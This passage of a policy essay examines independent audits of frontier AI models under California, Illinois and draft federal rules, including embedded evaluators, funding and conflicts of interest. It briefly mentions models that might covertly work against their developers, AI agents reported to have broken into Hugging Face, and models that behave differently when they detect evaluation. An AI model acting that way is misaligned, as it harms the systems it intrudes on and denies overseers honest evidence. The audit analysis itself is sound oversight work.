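| Ban unregistered covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The May date applies to the IVO criteria. Auditors should be able to register voluntarily for 13 months before registration becomes mandatory, which gives the agency some time to find problems with the registry.

The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger rules, including whether large developers should have to let IVOs work inside their laboratories. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers.

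### What California's advisers recommended

The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on the day of the deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency reporting. It would require independent verification of large developers. The state would set baseline standards, licensed IVOs would turn these into test procedures, and regulators would receive the unredacted findings. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that verification would continue through training, development and deployment. By November, state safety standards were under consideration again, after legislators had removed them from SB 813 in the summer.

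CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two further proposals on independence. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise, and it should consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Random assignment was part of the package that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, but California's advisers ask only that the state consider some form of assignment.

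A third proposal would fund a public computing service called CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. This seems a mistake, because it would tax thorough audits more heavily. If an ordinary audit costs $500,000 and a thorough one $2 million, a 10% surcharge adds $50,000 to the first and $200,000 to the second. A levy on developers' capital spending, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest for their evaluation fund, wouldn't make thorough audits more expensive.

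None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Legislators could propose new bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

### Compulsory audits elsewhere

Illinois legislators had already gone further than California's. SB 315, as they passed it in 2026, requires large-model developers with revenue above $500 million to hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law every year, starting in 2028. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. They must report material deviations, explain their methods, and disclose their staff's conflicts of interest. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can see the full reports, while the public gets a high-level summary.

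US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. A federal centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The centre would receive the results, refer possible violations to the attorney general and publish aggregate findings.

| Regime | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who receives the findings? |
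|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | The developer and state officials, with a public summary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from a licensed list | A federal centre, which publishes aggregate findings |
| California's November proposals | Yes, continuously | Possibly the state | State regulators |

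The Illinois audit is stronger than anything California has enacted, but it mainly checks compliance. The law requires each developer to write and follow its own safety framework. A developer that promises to send its model 1,000 harmful requests, and does so, has kept its promise even if 100 of them are garbled. A developer that promises very little will also find it easier to get a clean report, the weakness Schwab identified in New York's RAISE Act.

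The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies agree to maintain internal safety controls and have outside auditors check those controls. The Accord can't be enforced in court, but it may have had some effect, because OpenAI cited its commitments under the Accord when it announced new agreements with evaluators that November.

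### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's first round. Depending on the evaluation, the outsiders can see source code, versions of a model saved during training, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. They can also question the researchers responsible. The four organisations have different jobs:

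| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, to help with debugging and alignment |

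This is far more than a rater can learn from a public chatbot. Apollo will see records of behaviour that OpenAI flagged and of how OpenAI intervened, which could reveal problems that no test was designed to find. Transluce's task of asking what a set of tests leaves out may be the most useful for judging ratings, because most audits only check whether the developer ran the tests.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. If it helps debug a model, it has an interest in the model turning out well. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor that had materially developed part of a system couldn't conduct a covered audit of that part. OpenAI's voluntary programme could adopt the same rule without waiting for 2029.

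OpenAI also chose all four evaluators, so it can decline to invite one back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, as CalMatters reports. This admission is more credible because it applies to his own organisation. Better access can increase the pressure, since an evaluator that depends on seeing unreleased models has more to lose than one with an ordinary subscription.

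Evaluators also need permission to publish. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve the text. Anthropic's proposal for legislation, summarised in the committee analysis, would let evaluators see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise both the report and the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic's support isn't disinterested, because a large developer could afford such a regime more easily than a small one. The publication rule is still better than the terms METR accepted, and California's legislators could copy it.

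### When the developer supplies the computing

AI companies can pay evaluators in computing credits instead of money. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the non-profit METR investigated, and OpenAI gave it computing credits for the work. METR could hardly have studied the agents without running models, and the credits spared it a large bill. But the credits are worth money, and they came from the company under investigation.

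A limited supply of credits can also weaken the test. Suppose an evaluator wants to try 900 agent tasks ten times each at $20 per attempt, for a total of $180,000. If the developer provides $50,000 in credits, the evaluator can afford fewer than three attempts per task, and will probably miss harmful behaviour that usually appears on the seventh or eighth attempt. The developer has in effect decided how thoroughly the evaluator can test, even though nobody has behaved dishonestly.

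California's laws wouldn't prevent this. AB 1405 allows reasonable compensation, and SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but a fixed grant of credits doesn't depend on the result. A better rule would require the evaluator to state, before the test starts, how much computing it needs. The developer or a common fund would have to provide that amount, and the report would have to disclose any shortfall.

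### Who should choose the evaluator?

Much of the IVO idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, one of the governor's four advisers. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she proposed *regulatory markets* for AI. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each company must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper or better methods. If a regulator's clients keep missing the target, the government can take away its licence.

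Test methods for AI change in months, and a private regulator can replace a bad benchmark much faster than a legislature can amend technical rules in a statute. One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. To address this, Hadfield and Clark want the government to supervise the private regulators. That could work for car accidents, because the government can count them. It is much harder for catastrophic risks from AI, because a lenient regulator's clients could go years without an incident by luck.

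California's November proposals keep the licensed verifiers and the government's standards but might stop companies from choosing their verifier. That would reduce the pressure on verifiers to be lenient, but also some of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The state could restore some of that competition by giving more work to verifiers whose results others can reproduce.

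The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers shouldn't hire their own evaluators and offers insurance as an alternative. If a developer must insure itself against the harm its models cause, the insurer has a reason to want an accurate assessment, because a lenient one could leave it with a large claim. Insurers fund crash tests on cars for much the same reason.

Insurance works less well for the largest risks. Suppose a developer has a 1% annual chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $500 million. Precautions that halved the risk would save the public an average of $250 million a year, but would save the insurer only $2.5 million. The insurer might reasonably refuse to pay for a $5 million evaluation that the public would want. It would also have few past claims to base its price on. Insurance seems more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as an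 agent sending payments to the wrong account.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is close to true for unreleased models, but unsolicited raters also test public ones. Anthropic's proposal also mentions pooled funding, so at least one large developer accepts that evaluators shouldn't depend on a single company for their income.

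A public evaluator needs no fees from developers, but it answers to politicians. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House's relationship with the federal centre for AI testing has raised concerns about independence. Officials at the centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a federal centre in that position licensed every IVO, as the draft Act proposes, political pressure on that one centre might influence evaluators across the country. Keeping several funders and leaving unsolicited testers unlicensed would limit the effect of such pressure.

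### Is it too early?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, has called a state regime for AI auditors premature. While the bills were before the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups made a similar case in a letter on AB 1405. They described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked settled procedures and enough resources for complex audits. TechNet also warned that developers could face conflicting sets of best practices, citing separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

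When the committee wrote its analysis, California had repeatedly considered bills with compulsory audits but enacted none of them. The analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. If a state waits for the auditing profession to mature before writing such rules, and auditors wait for the rules before building the profession, neither will happen soon.

The industry groups are right about detailed test methods. If California had set a standard in 2025 that measured coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, it would have written an unreliable benchmark into law. The groups' argument is much weaker against rules on records and conflicts of interest. An auditor can keep its documents for ten years, or avoid auditing its own work, even if no one knows the best way to test an agent.

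The worry about conflicting state laws is also reasonable, though SB 813 reduces it a little. The agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and let companies reuse audits they obtained for similar purposes.

### How much an audit lets a reader conclude

"Independently audited" can describe a two-week review of documents or a year of work inside the laboratory. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough an audit was. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

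Such a label would be useful beside a grade, as the name of the harness is beside a benchmark score. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably rank low, because it was time-limited and relied partly on results that OpenAI supplied. Embedded evaluators could rank higher if they can check such results themselves.

An assurance level measures how firmly the evidence supports a claim, so even a narrow claim can have a high level. An auditor with complete access could establish beyond doubt that the scorer in the constructed example flagged 40 answers, but that finding would give no information about the unsafe answers it missed. Readers therefore need to see the claim as well as its assurance level.

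### A qualified evaluator with a bad test

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. This is weak protection against faulty benchmarks, because an honest, competent and independent auditor could have used SWE-bench Verified or R-Judge before anyone found their faults.

Suppose the developer in the constructed example had promised the test in its SB 53 framework, so that the rating became part of a covered audit. The table compares a registered auditor, an Illinois compliance auditor and an embedded evaluator with access like that of OpenAI's four:

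| Fault | Registered auditor in California | Annual audit in Illinois | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken test items | Only if someone checks the records | Only if the auditor examines the test itself | Yes, if it reads the requests |
| Faulty scoring | Only if someone checks the records | Only if the auditor rescores answers | Yes, if it rereads the answers |
| Weak elicitation | No | No | Yes, if it may run its own attacks |
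| Selective reporting | Only if the developer shows it all five variants | In part, through access to necessary materials | Yes, if it can see every variant |
| Evaluation awareness | No | No | In part, from training data and the model's internals |
| Poor construct validity | In part, if the report describes its limits | No | In part, if gaps in the tests are within its task |
| Conflict of interest | In part | In part, through disclosure | No, because the developer still chooses it |

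The embedded evaluator could correct the most faults, but every "yes" in its column depends on the terms of its agreement. If the developer lets it study only monitoring software, it may never see the 100 garbled requests or the four variants that scored worse. Neither California's laws nor the Accord sets minimum terms for such an agreement. According to UA.News's summary, the November recommendations would require "sufficient access". Legislators would have to specify that this includes the rejected variants and enough computing power for repeated attempts.

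Licensing could also keep bad methods in use. If the state approves the benchmarks an IVO lists in its application, the IVO may hesitate to replace one that turns out to be flawed. SB 813 does require the agency to review its criteria regularly. Requiring IVOs to publish errors they find in their own tests and re-score the affected models would help. EU law requires this of credit rating agencies when an error in their method has changed a rating.
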